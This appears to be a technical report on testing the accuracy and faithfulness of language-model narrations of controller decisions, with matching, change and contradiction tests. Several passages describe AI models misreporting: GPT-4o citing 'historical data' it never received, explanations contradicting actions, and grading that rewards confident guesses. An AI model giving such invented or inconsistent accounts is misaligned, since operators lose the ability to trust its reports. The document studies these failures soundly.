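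When the prompt set no special priority, only Mistral, Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o kept the average error below 1 °C. Qwen3-14B had the lowest error, at 0.086 °C. When prompted to minimize heating, Mistral used the fan to regulate the temperature, and its average error rose to 6.5 °C.

The paper compares the explanations on five qualities. *Robustness to misinterpretation* is whether the model understands what the heater and fan do. *Coherence* is whether the model's action matches its explanation. *Depth* is whether the explanation goes beyond the direction of the error, for example by weighing energy use. *Cohesiveness* is whether the explanation connects the error, the equipment and the goal, and *temporal reasoning* is whether it considers past and expected temperatures. Østensen and colleagues describe the explanations as improving steadily with model size, from Gemma-3, which wrote that the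 fan would warm the box, to Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o.

None of these five qualities depends on the numbers being right, so a narration that gives a wrong temperature could do well on all of them. The examples below come from minute 30 of the run with minimal heating.

| Model | Box | Setpoint | Gap | What the model wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 24.00 °C | 26.83 °C | −2.83 | The fan is "already at 20C" | Wrong, 20 °C is the room |
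| Phi-4 Mini | 25.51 °C | 26.83 °C | −1.32 | 1.9 °C below setpoint | Wrong |
| Mistral 7B | 23.86 °C | 26.83 °C | −2.97 | Turn on the fan "to reduce the temperature" | Wrong direction for a cold box |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.61 °C | 26.83 °C | −0.22 | 26.0 °C, 0.4 °C below setpoint, then 0.2 °C below | Only the last figure is right |
| GPT-4o | 26.77 °C | 26.83 °C | −0.06 | An error of 0.0 °C | Rounding |

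Rounding a reading to one decimal place moves it by at most 0.05 °C, so a gap between two rounded readings can be off by at most 0.1 °C. GPT-4o's zero is off by 0.06 °C, which is harmless and matches the result of subtracting the rounded readings, 26.8 minus 26.8. Phi-4 Mini's 1.9 is off by 0.58 °C and Qwen3-14B's 26.0 by 0.61 °C, far more than rounding can explain.

GPT-4o drew a less harmless conclusion from its zero. It turned the heater off and wrote that this would maintain the current temperature, but the box was in a 20 °C room and would slowly cool.

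Some of the errors may have come from pasting the wrong entry into the tables. Qwen3-14B's false sentence also appears, word for word, in the run without priorities, where it is correct because the log has 25.97 °C and a setpoint of 26.36 °C. Phi-4 Mini's 25.51 °C also appears in the run with minimal fan use, where the stated gap of 1.3 °C is correct.

The paper also reports that the actions of Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o always matched their explanations, but its tables contain exceptions. In the run with minimal fan use, GPT-4o noted that the heater had been at 0.40 and proposed to "slightly reduce" it, but then set it to 0.50. In another run, it proposed to cut the heater to zero, but its plan started with the heater at 0.50. An operator who read only the text would misunderstand what the heater was doing.

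### Copying, comparing and computing numbers

A narrator can copy a reading from the log, compare two readings, or compute a value that isn't in the log, such as a gap or a total. These tasks differ in difficulty.

Copying usually fails because the model picks up the wrong number. The 20 °C in Gemma-3's text was in the prompt, but it belonged to the room. A number's position can strongly affect whether the model copies it. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) describes arithmetic problems that two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, had almost always solved. When the researchers placed a wrong number at the end of the written working, the models gave that number as their answer 87 to 95% of the time. A practitioner can recognise a copying error by searching the prompt for the false value and finding it under another label.

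Comparing numbers is harder because a model receives text in chunks called tokens, and a decimal may be split into separate tokens for the digits before and after the point. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the well-known mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to this splitting, since 11 is larger than 9. A model could make the same mistake with log readings of 26.11 and 26.9 °C. Gemma-3 got an easier comparison wrong in the heated box, when it placed a temperature of 25.00 °C above a setpoint of 25.00 °C.

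Ni also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. All three did better at reading and comparing numbers than at computing with them, by 19 percentage points on average and by 27 on longer numbers. Letting Gemini 3 reason at length helped it most when computing with long numbers. But it lowered its overall share of exact answers on numbers of ordinary length from 92.5% to 86.4%, and most plant readings are short. Some scores look too low to trust, such as 26.4% for one setting of Gemini 3 on school word problems, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

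The best evidence on how well language models compute in an engineering setting comes from a recent benchmark, *PS-HalluBench*. Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) wrote 200 questions about electricity networks and had ten models answer them without calculators, code or search. Two of the authors graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them.

The models answered the 40 numerical questions correctly 31% of the time. GPT-5.4 led with 60%, followed by Qwen3.5-27B with 55%. On questions about broken limits, the overall score was lower, at 21.75%, though GPT-5.4 scored 62.5%. For these questions, a model often has to calculate the voltages and flows in a network before comparing them with the limits, so a low score may reflect errors in the calculation more than in the comparison.

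Subtracting 26.0 from 26.3 for a narration is much easier than answering these questions, which were difficult by design. Several of the ten models are also small, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would get a temperature gap wrong. They are still a reason for caution with narrations that total heat loads, estimate savings or predict what another action would have done.

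A text with a computing error typically copies the readings correctly but gets differences, totals or percentages wrong. Another sign is two different values for the same gap, as in Qwen3-14B's text.

This weakness lessens as models improve. GPT-5.1 scored 32.5% on the questions about limits, about half of GPT-5.4's score. GPT-5.4 also did better with outside help when asked to place generators in a network. It found the best positions in 8 of 40 cases by itself and in 28 when a solver evaluated its proposals over five rounds. A simple rule of thumb with the same solver found them in 22, so much of the gain came from the solver.

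### Textbook knowledge in place of the data

Most of the writing about heating, cooling and control that language models have learned from describes controllers that behave sensibly. When a controller does something odd, the model may still give the usual reason. This could explain why one of the cooling narrations attributed a coolant split to demand when the coolest and least loaded branch was getting the most coolant.

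In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested how much explanations depend on such knowledge. They used Lunar Lander, a simple simulation popular in research, in which a trained policy fires engines to land a craft between two markers. Its state has eight values: position, speed, tilt, rate of turning and whether each leg touches the ground. They collected 44 failed landings, gave the last steps of each to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2, and asked why the landing had failed. To disguise the simulation, they then repeated the test after removing every mention of Lunar Lander and reversing the way the prompt represented the state. GPT-5 also scored each explanation for correctness by comparing it with one written by a person.

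With the name hidden, correctness rose for DeepSeek-R1 but fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2. Those two models' explanations scored as well as before or better on everything else, including helpfulness and coherence, so a reader would have had no warning that they were less correct.

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues think this suggests that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relied on prior knowledge of the simulation, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the data. They add that the differences were modest and that the partial disguise may not have suppressed that knowledge. As a judge, GPT-5 may also have scored its own writing too highly, though it would have done so both with and without the disguise.

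The drop may instead have occurred because hiding the name "Lunar Lander" took away useful information. The name indicates what the craft is supposed to do, and without it a model has to infer the goal. In that case, the models' remembered knowledge was correct and helped them. The experiment therefore shows that two of the models depended on prior knowledge, but not that this knowledge overrode the data. A better test would keep the name and change the physics, for example by making one engine push the wrong way, and check whether the explanations reflected the change.

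The heated box gives a small example of a model stating an aim from general knowledge instead of the one it was given. In the run where the first priority was to use the fan as little as possible, GPT-4o repeatedly said its aim was to save energy, which is the purpose of most controllers but wasn't requested here.

Generic narrations give reasons that would suit any plant of the same kind and mention nothing particular to the decision. Unusual decisions are the best place to look for them, because the usual reason is most likely to be false there. This problem may not fade in stronger models. GPT-5 was the newest of the three models and still lost correctness, and a model that knows more about cooling also has more standard reasons to offer.

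### Requests for length

The record for one decision may contain only half a dozen facts that matter, so a model asked for 500 words has to fill the remaining space with something else.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how response length affects factual accuracy in short biographies written by GPT-4o (*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*). They changed only the requested length and checked each fact against Wikipedia and web search. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500.

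A longer text also contains more facts, so the number of errors rises more than the error rate does. If every 100 words contain ten facts, the short biography would have about half an error on average (5.5% of 10), and the long one nearly five (9.5% of 50).

Zhao and colleagues tested whether early mistakes cause later ones by planting a false statement in the opening sentence of a text and letting GPT-4o continue. From the third sentence on, the text was as accurate as it was without the false statement. Accuracy fell more when the model stayed on one topic than when it moved between several, so they concluded that it was running out of facts it had learned well.

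These biographies were written from memory, whereas a narrator is given the log. But a narrator also runs out of relevant facts, and much sooner than a biographer does. The narration then tends to start with readings and end with claims about efficiency, sustainability or society. A practitioner can check for this by comparing the share of uncheckable and empty claims in the first and last thirds of the text. A stronger model may pad with fewer falsehoods, but it still has to pad, so lowering the word count is the better solution.

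### Grading that rewards a confident guess

Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that score well. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise the score but never lower it, so training under this rule does little to teach a model to admit when it doesn't know.

Grading narrations creates the same pressure. The experts who reviewed Naug and colleagues' cooling texts checked whether each one accounted for every part of the action. A text stating that the log contained no reason for a valve setting would have done badly on this check, while one with an invented reason could have passed. Generic language is also safe, because a grader can rarely prove it false.

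Training can also reduce wrong answers by rewarding models for declining to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward did this without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Current models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong guesses. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, a measure of wrong guesses. In an earlier edition of the rankings, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate at 1%, so a model can evidently be good at declining to answer without knowing much.

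Guessing has still become rarer in at least one family of models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first reported hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, then changed them to 2% and 9.4% within hours. The revision makes the exact figures hard to rely on, but the newer model had the lower rate both times. Neither source reports tests of explanations of a control log.

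One way to check for this cause in a plant is to search a few hundred narrations for any that report a missing value. Sensors drop out and forecasts arrive late, so a narrator that never mentions a gap is probably writing as if some missing values were present. A quick test is to delete a reading from one record, run the narrator again and see whether it mentions the gap.

### Scaled values and conflicting reports

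Engineers often rescale the inputs of a trained policy so that every value lies between 0 and 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Suppose the heated box has a range of 15 to 35 °C, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A temperature of 26.3 °C becomes 0.565, and the limit of 28 °C becomes 0.65. A narrator that receives these scaled values without the range can report that the box is below the limit, but not by how many degrees. The difference of 0.085 looks tiny, but it represents 1.7 °C.

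Numbers like these can lose almost all their influence on a model. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) gave four open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters sensor data that conflicted with a statement from the user. In one case, a wearable device's motion sensors indicated walking while the user claimed to be sitting. The model had to choose among four activities, and the sensors were always right.

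The motion data was given only as numbers with technical labels, such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801". With this data, all four models gave answers that agreed with the user in at least 90% of cases and with the sensors in less than 2%. The largest model did no better than the smallest.

Health readings had clear names, units and a personal baseline, such as a resting heart rate of 95 beats per minute against a usual 65. For these readings, the two Qwen models' answers agreed with the sensors in more than half of the cases and with the user in 15% or fewer. The other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, mostly gave answers that agreed with neither.

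The paper describes this as misplaced trust, but the models may have been unable to read the motion data, which would leave the user's sentence as the only evidence they could use. Two of them were also tested on sensor data alone, and they were right only 28.6 to 40.5% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues also attribute most of the effect to the format. They point out that Llama-3.1-8B followed the user even though it had not been trained to please people, but they caution that the tasks differed in subject as well as in format.

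Translating the sensor numbers into words raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy across all the conflicts from 4.0% to 15.5%, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed at 15.1%.

A temperature in degrees is closer to the health readings than to the motion data, so the results are less worrying for a narrator that receives ordinary units. The risk is greatest when a prompt combines scaled values with prose, such as an operator's note that branch 2 is running hot. If the narration repeats the note and cites no reading for branch 2, the model probably relied on the note instead of the readings. Decimals with no unit, or adjectives such as "moderate" in place of readings, suggest that the narrator received scaled values. No model can convert a scaled value such as 0.565 back into degrees without the range used to scale it. Larger models did not solve the problem in the range of sizes that Zhang and colleagues tested,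 though they did not test the large commercial models.

### Values that never reached the prompt

*Large Language Models for Control* describes a case in which GPT-4o cited data it had never received. The model had to bring a box from 28.4 to 31.0 °C, using an earlier experiment as a guide. Its first database query returned the experiment's start and end times, but the query for the temperatures and settings never ran. GPT-4o still set the heater to 0.75, turned on the fan, which works against the heater, and cited "historical data". The paper suggests blocking any action until at least one row of data has arrived. This is a single case, not an experiment, but anyone who logs the queries can spot the same failure.

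Chowdhury and colleagues tested a related skill, noticing when information is missing. Their benchmark includes 21 questions that can't be answered from the information given. In one, the model must say which way power flows along a line, given only the size of the voltage at each end. The direction depends on the relative timing of the two voltages. The ten models handled 41% of these questions correctly, compared with 78% of 19 similar questions that could be answered. The prompt did not encourage them to point out missing information. GPT-5.4 got 87.5% of the two groups combined right, so stronger models seem better at noticing gaps.

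A stronger model can notice that information is missing from the record, but it cannot recover it. Suppose a controller changes the supply temperature setpoint to 22 °C on two occasions, once from 21 °C and once from 23 °C, and the records are otherwise identical. If the record omits the previous setpoint, the narrator receives the same prompt both times. "The controller raised the setpoint" is then true on one occasion and false on the other, and no model can tell which from the prompt. The narrator can give the new setpoint and say that the previous one is missing, or it can guess the direction of the change.

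Missing information in the prompt is the easiest cause to recognise. It can be found by listing the values needed to check each claim and searching the prompt for them. Checking words such as "raised", "still", "again" and "usual" requires history, and checking "safe" and "tolerable" requires a limit. If the value is absent, changing the model won't help.

A longer prompt won't necessarily help either. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues also tried adding the full documentation of each simulation. On average, the explanations scored lower on every measure, mainly because they became wordier and followed the instructions less closely. Correctness improved only for Llama 3.2, the weakest of the three models. For the supply temperature above, one extra line with the previous setting would be enough.

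## Detecting templated narrations across many decisions

Some faults become visible only when several narrations are compared. The generic narration of the heated box, for example, fits its own record but would also fit many others. Templated text stays nearly the same when the record changes. An engineer can check for it by asking a reader to match narrations to records, changing a record and having the model narrate it again, or searching a batch of narrations for contradictions.

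### Matching narrations to records

In the matching test, a reader or program receives one narration and *k* records and has to pick the record that the narration describes. The engineer first removes timestamps and serial numbers, which would give the answer away. If the narration is purely generic, the reader or program can only guess and will be right about 1/*k* of the time.

Research on image descriptions uses a similar idea. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) call a description more specific the better it picks out its own image from a set of others. They had GPT-4o-mini write two longer captions for each of 5,000 photographs that already had short human captions. One padded the original without adding information, and the other merged the details of five human captions. A program then ranked all the photographs by how well they fitted each caption. On average,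 the right photograph came 12th for the detailed captions, 27th for the short originals and 34th for the padded ones, so padding did not make the captions more specific.

*It's Just Another Day* (2024) applies a similar test to video. A program represents captions and clips as points in the same space and retrieves the clip nearest to each caption. The test also counts how often the right clip is among the nearest two, three or five, so a caption gets some credit for narrowing the choice to a few clips.

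Suppose an engineer has 200 narrations, each to be matched to one of ten candidate records. Guessing would give 200 × 1/10 = 20 correct matches on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2. Guessing would produce 29 or more correct matches only about 3% of the time, so a score of 29 is reasonable evidence that the narrations contain some information about the records.

The score also gives a rough estimate of how many narrations identify their record. If a share *s* of them always lead the reader to the right record and the rest leave the reader guessing, the accuracy *a* is

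$$a = s + \frac{1-s}{k} \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

With 164 correct matches, *a* is 0.82 and *s* is (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.8. Copied numbers may account for most of this high score. A reader can match "The box is at 26.3 °C and the controller is maintaining an optimal balance" by searching the records for 26.3, although the rest of the sentence would fit any record.

The engineer therefore repeats the test with every number in the narrations masked, including percentages and numbers written as words. The records keep their numbers, so the reader can still check a phrase such as "above the limit". If the correct matches drop to 56, *a* is 0.28 and *s* is 0.2. In this invented batch, the reader can identify the record from 80% of the narrations with the numbers but only 20% without them, so most of the wording around the numbers is interchangeable.

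A low masked score doesn't always mean the narrations are templated, because similar decisions should get similar text. In two examples from Hewlett Packard Enterprise's documentation of the cooling simulator, branch 3 is the warmest and gets most of the coolant, 96.3% at step 1 and 76.6% at step 2. With the numbers masked, the main difference between the two narrations is that one describes a "significant thermal hotspot" and the other a "moderate thermal concern". If a heater stays at 0.30 through a quiet night, even a perfect narrator will write much the same sentence every minute, and nobody could match the sentences to their records.

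The choice of candidates therefore matters as much as their number. In one *CaTS-Bench* test, a model reads a caption and picks the series it describes from four options. Qwen-2.5-Omni-7B was right 98% of the time when the wrong options came from other subjects, 96% when they came from the same subject, and 69% when they were shuffled, reversed or slightly altered copies of the right series. For the heated box, a useful wrong candidate has nearly the same temperature as the true record but a different forecast or action. A record from a day when the box was ten degrees colder makes the test too easy.

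The reader can also make mistakes when matching narrations to records. On the harder questions in *CaTS-Bench*, people matched 83% of the captions, GPT-4o 77% and Claude 3 Haiku 57%. These models are old, but any reader needs a trial run first. An engineer can write 20 careful narrations of the same records and count how many the reader matches correctly. That figure is a realistic ceiling for the batch, because it reflects both the reader's mistakes and how similar the records are.

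A quicker screen compares the narrations only with one another. *CaTS-Bench* used this on its machine-written captions, counting two as near-duplicates if their similarity score was above 0.95, and found near-duplicates in 2.3% of cases. Because the screen doesn't use the records, it can't show whether narrations are alike because the model reused a template or because little happened that night.

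The matching test can't show that a narration is true. A reader would probably still match the specific but wrong narration of the heated box, with 23.6 °C in place of 26.3 °C, to the 14:00 record, because the setpoint, the sunlight and the heater change all fit. In a similar test, Kapur and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini falsify one detail in each of 37 accurate captions. The right photograph's average rank fell only from 17th to 31st out of 5,000. They warn that their measure does not replace checking for invented details.

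### Changing one value at a time

In the change test, an engineer copies a record, alters a value that decided the action, and has the model narrate the copy. The sentence about that value should change. The engineer then restores the value, alters one that did not affect the decision, and checks that the explanation keeps its meaning.

In the heated box at 14:00, the controller ran the fan because sunlight was forecast. The engineer replaces the sunlight with cloud and lowers the predicted temperature from 28.9 to 26.4 °C, but leaves the heater at 0 and the fan on. Changing only the sunlight wouldn't be enough, because the old prediction of 28.9 °C would still exceed the 28 °C limit. The altered record contains no good reason to run the fan, and a careful narrator would report that. A narrator that still writes about sunlight, or about an "optimal balance", isn't using the forecast. For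 the irrelevant edit, the engineer could add the humidity of the corridor outside, which the controller never receives, and change it from 41 to 55%.

This tests only the narrator. The controller never faced the altered record, and edits that query the controller itself serve a different purpose.

Language models also vary their wording between runs, so the engineer has to compare claims rather than wording. Suppose the engineer tests one decisive edit and one irrelevant edit on each of 50 records. The relevant claim changes after 41 of the decisive edits (82%) and 6 of the irrelevant ones (12%). The difference of 70 percentage points is more informative than the 82% alone, because a model that often changed its claims at random would also change them after most decisive edits.

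### Four systems and an altered time series

Chen, Ni and colleagues ran a large version of this test in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (October 2026). They tested four systems that answer questions about series of measurements: TimeOmni-1, ChatTS, Time-MQA and TimeOmni-VL. All four build on open models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The 2,600 test items covered forecasting, spotting anomalies, recognising patterns, comparing series, diagnosing causes and choosing an action.

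Each system answered every question with the original series and with six altered inputs, while the question stayed the same. The researchers shuffled the values, replaced them all with their mean, with random noise or with zeros, swapped in a series from another item, or removed the series.

The table shows how removing the series affected pattern recognition. The last two columns cover a different task, comparing series, and include only cases where an edit changed the right answer. A *correct update* fits the edited series, and a *stale answer* fits the original one. All figures are percentages.

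| System | Accuracy with series | Accuracy without | Answers that changed | Correct updates | Stale answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeOmni-1 | 60.5 | 52.8 | 48.2 | 78.9 | 15.0 |
| ChatTS | 59.9 | 59.2 | 30.5 | 82.9 | 6.1 |
| Time-MQA | 55.1 | 44.0 | 34.7 | 50.8 | 18.0 |
| TimeOmni-VL | 58.4 | 58.9 | 48.0 | 78.0 | 5.5 |

ChatTS and TimeOmni-VL changed 30.5% and 48% of their answers without the series, but their accuracy stayed about the same because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Average scores before and after can hide such changes, so an engineer running the change test should compare narrations pair by pair.

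The anomaly task produced answers very close to templated narrations. Without the series, TimeOmni-1, Time-MQA and TimeOmni-VL labelled every item normal, which was right 45.6% of the time, and ChatTS labelled every item anomalous, which was right 54.4% of the time. With the series, the systems were right 60.7 to 70.9% of the time. In a well-run plant, a narrator that always wrote "all temperatures are within limits" would be right far more often than either constant answer was here.

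The correct updates show that the systems do respond to their input. Chen and colleagues worked out the new right answer after each edit wherever they could. On that subset, TimeOmni-VL's accuracy was 39.0% measured against the original answers and 74.4% against the new ones. An answer that no longer matches the original may therefore be correct for the edited data. The same applies to narrations, so the engineer should write down what a correct text must contain before running the narrator on the edited record.

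The high rates of correct updates somewhat overstate how well the systems update, though. About 71% of these cases came from series that the researchers had flattened or set to zero, which removes most differences between the series. When they swapped in a real series from another item, the systems updated correctly in only 45 to 67% of cases and gave the stale answer in 16 to 27%. These realistic edits are a harder test than obviously artificial ones, and closer to what a narrator would encounter in a plant.

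Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol check the written reasoning of TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL against the original series. It judged 49.4% of TimeOmni-1's claims and 50.1% of TimeOmni-VL's to be supported. A human annotator agreed with 95.8% of its verdicts on a sample of 240 claims. In one case, TimeOmni-1 correctly calculated ranges of 14 and 7.29 for two series, then concluded that the second range was larger.

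So a system can react to its input and still describe it badly, and the change test can miss this. A narrator might update "28.9 °C" to "26.4 °C" and still write that the fan came on to prevent a breach of the limit, and an engineer who only looked for a change would pass it. The percentages for these four systems are little guide to how a current general-purpose model would do, because the systems are specialised and small by late-2026 standards, and they answered questions instead of narrating decisions.

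### Collecting contradictions

In the contradiction test, an engineer collects everything the narrator has written about one variable, sorts it by the variable's value, and looks for statements that can't all be true. This test doesn't require edited records.

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) introduced a test of this kind in *Make Up Your Mind!* for models that explain their own answers. In their example, a model explains one answer with "there is a dog in the image" and another, about the same image, with "there is no dog in the image". They tested a neural network, older than today's large language models, that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their program took an explanation, wrote its opposite, and searched for an input that would make the network produce that opposite. From 9,824 test items it found 540 distinct contradictory pairs, and they estimated that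 about 443 of these came from realistic inputs. They also tried three times to find contradictions by reading through explanations and found none, which is a good reason to sort narrations by variable instead of skimming them.

Some statements contradict each other in any situation, such as "warmer coolant removes more heat" and "warmer coolant removes less heat". Others, such as "the box is too hot" and "the box is too cold", contradict each other only if they describe the same situation, since a box can be too hot at noon and too cold at midnight.

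A contradiction also does not show what went wrong. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023) gives the example of a car that stops and explains that the light was green. The light may have been green, in which case the car should have kept going, or the car may have stopped for a red light and given a false explanation. Camburu and colleagues add that two contradictory explanations can both be faithful if the model noticed a dog one time and missed it the other.

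### Opposite readings of one pump

The step-by-step examples in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's documentation suit this test well, because each narration comes with the numbers it explains and an expert's comment. The company does not name the language model that wrote them. Sorting six of the examples by what the narrations call differential pressure gives this:

| Step | Pressure | How the narration describes the action | Advice |
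|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.185 | Highly aggressive cooling | Raise the pressure |
| 2 | −1.197 | Proactive cooling | None |
| 9 | −1.043 | Gentle circulation at minimal power | None |
| 7 | −0.823 | Saving pump energy | Raise the temperature setpoint |
| 13 | 1.765 | Perhaps meeting a need elsewhere in the plant | None |
| 22 | 1.869 | Highly aggressive cooling | Reduce the pressure |

The narrator describes both the lowest and the highest pump pressures as aggressive cooling, and the values between them as anything from gentle to proactive. At step 5 it recommends raising the pressure to a positive value to save energy, but at step 22 it recommends drastically reducing a positive pressure for the same purpose. The advice at step 5 also conflicts with itself, because it pairs a higher pressure with a lower coolant flow, and higher pressure normally increases flow.

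The rest of the action seems unlikely to explain the word "aggressive" at step 5, because its temperature setpoint is 0.625, the highest in any of these step-by-step examples, and warmer coolant means gentler cooling.

The meaning of the sign is uncertain. Naug and colleagues list pump flow among the policy's actions, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's description of the simulator lists a pump speed scaled from −1 to 1. Neither lists a pressure, so "differential pressure" is probably another name for one of these, although 1.869 and −2.185 both fall outside the scale. The narration at step 5 is wrong if larger values mean more pumping, and the one at step 22 is wrong if they mean less, so the test exposes a fault either way.

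The temperature setpoint gets similar treatment. At all three of the steps below, the narrator describes the blade groups as very cold.

| Step | Blade temperatures (scaled) | Temperature setpoint | Reading of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.18 to −0.12 | −1.211 | Conserves energy |
| 16 | −0.41 to −0.39 | −2.427 | Wastes considerable energy |
| 25 | −0.51 to −0.45 | −1.498 | Illogical and wasteful |

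The narrator has more reason to mention waste at steps 16 and 25, where the blades are colder and the setpoints are lower. But supplying colder coolant takes more cooling, so although a setpoint of −1.211 might waste less than one of −1.498, neither lowers energy use. The narrator applies the same logic at step 7, where it recommends raising a setpoint of −0.079 to save energy. It doesn't explain why a much lower setpoint should count as saving energy two steps later.

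The experts endorsed all of these readings. They called the guidance "spot-on" at step 22 and the recommendation "absolutely correct" at step 5. They agreed that the policy was prioritising energy savings at step 9 and overcooling at steps 16 and 25. Each comment deals with a single example, and an expert who sees only step 5 has little reason to suspect a clash with step 22.

### GPT-4o and a box that both holds and loses its heat

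The heated-box experiment contains a clearer contradiction because its units are plain and its physics is simple. In two of the cases Østensen and colleagues printed, the box is at 25 °C, the room is at 20 °C, and GPT-4o leaves both the heater and the fan off. In the first case, the setpoint is 25 °C, and GPT-4o explains that the devices can stay off "to maintain the current state". In the second, the setpoint is 20 °C and the prompt includes an instruction to use the fan as little as possible. GPT-4o explains that the temperature will fall towards the setpoint "without any intervention".

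The setpoint does not itself affect the box's temperature. With the same temperatures and settings, the box will either cool or stay at 25 °C, so one of the explanations must be wrong. The first is wrong for a real box that loses heat to a cooler room, but the second would be wrong in Østensen and colleagues' simplified physics model, which assumes that no heat escapes through the walls.

GPT-4o seems to have described whatever effect was needed to reach the setpoint. This is only a guess from two cases, whose prompts also differed in their priorities. An engineer could check it with a change test, altering only the setpoint while keeping the record and the action fixed, to see whether the predicted temperature changes too.

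GPT-4o also gave the same reason, maintaining the temperature, for two conflicting decisions. It turned the heater off when the box was at 26.77 °C, but in another run, with the box at 26.38 °C and the room equally cool, it set the heater to 0.50. The warmer box loses slightly more heat, so it should need at least as much heating to hold its temperature.

Finding no contradictions is weak evidence that a narrator is sound. A narrator can be consistently wrong, for example if it always writes that warmer coolant removes more heat. It can also avoid contradictions by being vague, as when it writes "stable conditions" every minute.

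## Testing whether the stated reason is the controller's reason

A reason for a controller's action is a claim about what the controller would have done in other situations, but a log entry records only what it did in one. For example, "The fan came on because of the forecast" implies that the fan would have stayed off under a different forecast. The log entry for 14:00 contains only the actual forecast, so several causes can fit the same entry.

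*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two policies trained to play the same computer game. In one state both policies choose the same action, but they have learned different decision rules, so the true explanations differ. The two records are identical, so they don't show which explanation belongs to which policy.

A checker therefore has to find out how the controller responds to states that did not occur. Let $\pi(s)$ be the action that the controller chooses in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the same state with one value changed. If a narration gives that value as the cause, it implies that

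$$\pi(s') \ne \pi(s)$$

when the change is large enough to remove the cause. If the stated reason makes the value irrelevant, the action should stay the same. How directly anyone can test this depends on whether they can rerun the controller, inspect its optimisation problem, simulate the plant, or only read old logs.

### Editing the state and running the controller again

In one narration of the heated box, the stated reason for the fan was the 0.3 °C error. To test this, an engineer can copy the 14:00 record, set the box to exactly 26.0 °C to remove the error, leave the sunlight in the forecast and run a copy of the controller. If the fan still comes on, the error was unnecessary and the stated reason is false. The fan stayed off in the earlier run, which removed the sunlight and kept the error, so the two runs together would then identify the sunlight as the cause.

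Before editing anything, the engineer should run the copy of the controller on the original state and confirm that it reproduces the logged action. Many controllers store their previous action or running totals. If the copy starts with different stored values, its action may change for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Editing one value at a time can also mislead. Suppose the box is at 27.5 °C, well above its setpoint, and sunlight is expected. Either fact might be enough to start the fan. If the engineer removes only the sunlight, the fan still runs because the box is hot. If the engineer only cools the box, the fan still runs because of the sunlight. Each edit suggests that the edited value didn't matter, yet removing both causes turns the fan off. An unchanged action shows that a cause was not necessary, but it may still have been sufficient.

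Kim and colleagues automate such tests in a method called FAX, which works as follows:

1. A language model reads a question about the policy and chooses tools to investigate it. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to the action, and another tool summarises important moments in the game. A state editor changes inputs and runs the policy, while a search tool looks for small changes that alter the action.
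2. The model drafts an explanation from the results.
3. It splits the draft into claims and notes the evidence for each. Claims that rest only on SHAP, the summary or the model's general knowledge need testing.
4. For each of these, it plans up to three tests with the state editor or the search tool and writes down which result would contradict the claim.
5. It runs the tests and labels each claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
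6. It writes the final text, keeping corroborated claims, removing or rewriting refuted ones, and omitting or hedging the rest.

In the paper's example, a draft explanation is that the player made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails. SHAP cannot settle this because its output is an estimate, whereas the state editor returns the policy's actual choice.

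### Forty-one questions about a game

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. They trained one policy to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game was not enough to explain any of them. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each combining a policy, a game state and a question such as "When will the model sleep?"

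Qwen3-32B, an open model that is small by late-2026 standards, both wrote the explanations and evaluated them. As evaluator, it wrote five predictions for each explanation, each giving an edit to the state and the action that should follow. The researchers then made the edits and ran the policy. The faithfulness score is the share of predicted actions that occurred.

| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
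|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Raw tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Draft based on tool outputs | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Same, plus self-reflection | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Same, plus claim testing (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The plain model's explanations read well and seemed informative, but 86% of the predictions drawn from them were wrong. The informativeness score could not reflect these errors because the evaluator was instructed to ignore factual correctness and judge how confidently a user could make predictions, which makes the score closer to a measure of plausibility.

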